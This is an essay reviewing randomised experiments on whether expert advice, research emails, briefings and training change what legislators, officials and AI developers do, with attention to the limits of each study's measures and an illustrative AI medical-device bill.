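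## Experiments on what lawmakers and developers do with expert advice

Counting a technical office's reports doesn't show what legislators would have done without them. The 2018 evaluation of TechCongress fellows had the same problem because it had no comparison group. Researchers can address this by randomly choosing which offices receive advice. The two groups should then be alike on average in other ways, so a large difference afterwards probably comes from the advice.

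### Matching congressional offices with researchers

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, developed at Pennsylvania State University, connects congressional aides with academics. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested it in Congress in 2019, randomly assigning 96 offices to the service or to a control group that received only publicly available research materials (*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, 2021).

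In the first group, staff asked aides what they were working on and what they needed to know, then introduced them to a small team of suitable academics. The academics could, on request, write fact sheets, testify or comment on draft legal text. The experiment also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either this programme or standard training materials on working with policymakers.

Over the next six months, the offices introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 concerned children or families, and 108 of those contained research language, such as a reference to a study, a statistic or a call for new research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices with the service introduced at least one such bill. This figure compares the number of offices and doesn't measure a change in the number of bills.

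It is also unclear whether they mean 23% or 23 percentage points. Their figures correspond to 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were the same size, a 23% increase would mean about 33 such offices in one group and 27 in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. An increase of 23 points would mean about 35 and 25. The second reading fits better, because Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Even so, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from 4 to 42 points.

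In a survey, aides in the first group rated research 7% more useful for understanding issues (p = 0.04), but not significantly more useful for making policy decisions directly or for defending positions already taken. If the answers to the three questions are unrelated, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will reach p < 0.05 by luck. Researchers in the programme reported knowing more about lobbying rules, while those in the control group had less contact with policymakers than before.

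The trial dealt with child and family policy, which limits what it can show about AI. After decades of research on family programmes, an aide who asks what reduces teenage drug use can get an answer based on trials, but one who asks how much training compute makes a model dangerous can't. Many AI experts also work for the companies that a bill would regulate, a conflict of interest that is rarer among child psychologists. Crowley and colleagues think the method could work in other fields, but they acknowledge that it depends on relationships that take time to build.

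The measure that Crowley and Scott use in their article on juvenile justice bills might not work for AI bills either. They count phrases such as "data collection" and "data mining" as research language, but in an AI bill, data mining may be the practice that the sponsor wants to ban.

### Research by email

Meetings take a lot of staff time, so the same team tried email. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries and 1,016 to receive nothing. They made the first group larger because they thought it unethical to withhold information from more people than necessary during the COVID-19 pandemic.

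Between March 2020 and March 2021, legislators in the first group and their staff received up to 75 emails from researchers. Each email linked to a short fact sheet and included an offer to answer questions. A computer then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for roughly 200 phrases, such as "data shows" and "evidence-based".

Legislators who got the emails published 24% more posts with research language (95% confidence interval: 4% to 48%). The absolute effect was small. These legislators averaged 1.59 such posts over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group, or about one extra post for every four legislators. About 70% of legislators published none, and the emails had no clear effect on whether a legislator published any.

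Scott and colleagues didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so "Data shows that masks are useless" would have counted as research language. They also made a statistical error in the abstract, where they reported that legislators who got the emails wrote 31% fewer posts about producing new research. The ratio in the results is 0.31, which means 69% fewer.

### Stories and facts about AI

Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, did a similar experiment on AI policy in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices one of six messages, chosen at random. Two messages told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two only introduced the think tank. Within each pair, one message emphasised technological competition and the other ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police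 wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The experiment measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. Compared with messages that only introduced the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. The difference was too small to conclude that stories work better. Economic and ethical messages also did about equally well.

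These are relative increases. If, hypothetically, 5% of offices had responded to the introduction, 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to a story.

Clicking on a link also doesn't show that someone understood the issue. Someone who clicked on the Williams story may have learned that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but not how often it picks the wrong person, or how the error rate changes when police search a larger set of photographs. A legislator drafting limits on police searches needs to know both. Even attending the webinar shows only that someone was willing to learn. The experiment didn't test what participants knew afterwards or track what bills they wrote.

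Other experiments suggest that a message can get lawmakers' attention without persuading them. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes research in which policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use when the sender had experienced it. But *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies, an effect that advocates could miss if they counted only clicks.

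Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and among legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law. Email is therefore a cheap way to reach people who are new to the subject, but it works less well in the part-time legislatures that have the fewest experts of their own.

### Briefings on real bills

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested whether advice changed the positions legislators took. He worked for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 veterans bills and randomly assigned four of them to each of 76 legislators. This gave 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without.

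Zelizer gave the briefings himself, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He told each legislator what problem the bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarship credits, and would have cost more than $200,000 a year. His handouts named each bill's sponsors, but he didn't discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of it.

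Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Most of the effect came from legislators who had often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. The briefings seem to have made legislators more willing to cosponsor bills they were already inclined to like, with little sign that they won over opponents.

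One of the bills had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings covered it critically. Judging by his percentages, 51 of the 55 legislators without a briefing voted for the bill, compared with 16 of the 21 with one. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that advice helps legislators recognise a badly written rule. But the gap is three or four votes, its 95% confidence interval just includes zero, and Zelizer singled out the bill after seeing what happened to it.

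This is also hard to count as a success because the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. The legislators who had heard about the error were less likely to support a bill that no longer contained it. Some may have been acting on old information, as the Caltech researchers were when they criticized a requirement in California's SB 1047 that legislators had already softened. Advisers who tell legislators about an error also need to tell them when it has been fixed.

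Being heard on veterans policy was unusually easy, because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans and the legislature had no veterans committee. Anyone briefing legislators on AI has to compete for attention with companies, campaign groups and other advisers.

Research can also change a policy itself, at least when the policy is simple. *How Research Affects Policy* (2020) describes experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them. But these letters had already worked elsewhere, and legislators have no equally well-tested AI rule to copy.

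### Which evidence do policymakers believe?

Advice can also mislead if policymakers can't tell a good study from a bad one. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked policymakers to judge programmes whose features varied at random. The policymakers' recommendations depended mostly on the size of a programme's effect and its feasibility, and little on the evaluation method, sample size or statistical significance.

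Suppose a vendor says its software detects 99% of AI-written essays, based on a test of 50 essays, while a university tests the same software on 10,000 essays and finds that it detects 70%. A policymaker who looks only at the size of the effect will believe the vendor.

In other experiments, the Brazilian mayors and the education policymakers Nakajima studied did value larger studies more, although the education policymakers didn't prefer experiments to studies without random assignment. People may notice a study's size when they compare studies but forget about it when they choose a programme.

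Nakajima also found that research changed the education policymakers' beliefs substantially and lastingly only if it came with a short, plain explanation of how the researchers had produced it. In an experiment described in The Living Library's *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, politicians relied more on their existing attitudes when they received more evidence.

### Training officials

The clearest randomised evidence on AI training comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) assigned senior civil servants to AI workshops (*AI Education as State Capacity*). The training made them more willing to adopt AI and led them to allocate more money to digitisation. Citizens also rated the trained officials' efforts more highly, especially in land disputes. A separate session on AI and fairness had the opposite effect on all three outcomes.

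*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), a registered plan that appears to be the original one for this experiment, helps explain the contrast. It assigned 100 deputy ministers to a workshop on AI's benefits, 100 to one on its harms and 100 to no training. Officials who hear mainly about benefits may well spend more on technology, and those who hear about harms may spend less, but neither change shows that anyone corrected a false belief. The experiment measured support for using AI and how citizens saw the results, not whether officials could write better rules for AI.

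Pereira and Zelizer (2026), in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, offer a better design for testing a boot camp, though their course wasn't about AI. They recruited 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, who chose a date for a two-hour session without knowing its subject. Pereira and Zelizer then randomly assigned them to learn either how to use evidence or how to organise citizens' assemblies. Both groups had signed up and given the same amount of time, so a difference in enthusiasm couldn't explain the results.

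The course on evidence improved politicians' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political pressures still affected how they used it. Pereira and Zelizer registered the trial about 18 months after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures in advance.

Recent work on AI training mostly measures outcomes such as productivity and confidence. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) links a 20-hour course for civil servants in Brazil's Federal District to higher productivity, but without a randomised comparison. Apolitical (2026), which runs online courses for governments, says that it has trained 500,000 public servants and that 75% feel more confident using AI, though people can become more confident without knowing more. A trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*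 (2026), will test an AI tool that brings research to officials, but it isn't due to finish until January 2028.

A test of what people understand can be simple. In *AI-Voyager* (2026), participants used a chatbot to study a bill, then explained what it was about, named two important provisions and said whom it might affect. Trainers could ask officials the same questions, plus one about how a company would comply. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with officials learning about AI.

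### Developers with a policy to follow

Good advice to lawmakers achieves little if developers can't apply the resulting rule to their products. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 194 graduate students, 63% of whom had worked, interned or done research as data scientists. They had to write general information about an imaginary device that uses AI to look for diabetic eye disease, and an explanation of an individual result.

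In the first experiment, 124 students were randomly given one of six versions of a policy. Some got a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. The versions also differed in whether they stated a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. Students had to assess their own compliance, but it didn't affect their grades. The wording made almost no difference to what they produced.

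The next semester, another 70 students all got the detailed policy, and this time their grades depended on following it. They complied with more of the requirements, but only 20% stated what personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. In both semesters, Nahar and colleagues judged that more than 85% of the explanations for patients required knowledge of machine learning to understand. Nearly every student in the first group highlighted parts of the eye image, often without saying what the highlighting meant, and one printed the raw numbers for the top line of pixels.

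Here the technologists misunderstood their readers. One student objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts". That is true of many jobs, but patients still need documentation they can understand.

The comparison between semesters is weaker evidence than the first experiment because the stricter grading wasn't randomly assigned. The second group also knew which readers to write for, while the first had to choose. Still, the explanations didn't improve on one requirement that the second policy left out, which suggests that enforcement caused the improvement on the others. The researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on nurses and patients. They also had no group with extra training or a professional designer, so the experiment shows that a policy wasn't enough but doesn't show what would have been.

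Part of the policy was itself a poor proxy. It required explanations for untrained readers to be at an eighth-grade reading level, which the researchers checked with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Nahar and colleagues praise one student's summary, which names the disease, warns that it can cause blindness and tells the patient to see a specialist urgently. Its three sentences contain 41 words and about 74 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 11. The summary fails the test partly because "proliferative diabetic retinopathy" is a long name. Leaving out the name would improve the score but make it harder for the patient to look up the disease or tell another doctor about it.

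### A bill with plenty of evidence

Suppose a legislator drafts a bill on such devices. Its only requirement is that developers give every patient "a complete explanation of how the software reached its result, at an eighth-grade reading level". After meeting with academics, the legislator's aides add a call for a peer-reviewed study of the law's effects and an opening section citing two randomised trials in which patients were more likely to follow advice they understood.

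| Version | Contains research language? | Can a developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | No | No |
| Draft with the trials and the call for a study | Yes | No |
| Rewritten duty: tell patients that software read the scan, what it found, what to do next and whom to call | No | Yes |

The second version would count as a success in the congressional trial, although the duty is still just as impossible to fulfil. The model in the developer experiment has about 25 million parameters, and any readable account of how they produced one result would have to leave out almost everything. Even if the trials cited in the bill are excellent, they don't address this problem, because they concern patients rather than what software can explain.

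The third version would count as a bill without research language, but it is much better by the criteria for rule quality. A developer can put the four facts on one page, and an inspector can check that they are there. An academic commenting on the legal text, which the congressional programme allowed, might have suggested this wording. To find out whether academics' help leads to such wording, researchers would have to ask engineers and inspectors to judge the clauses without knowing which offices had received help.
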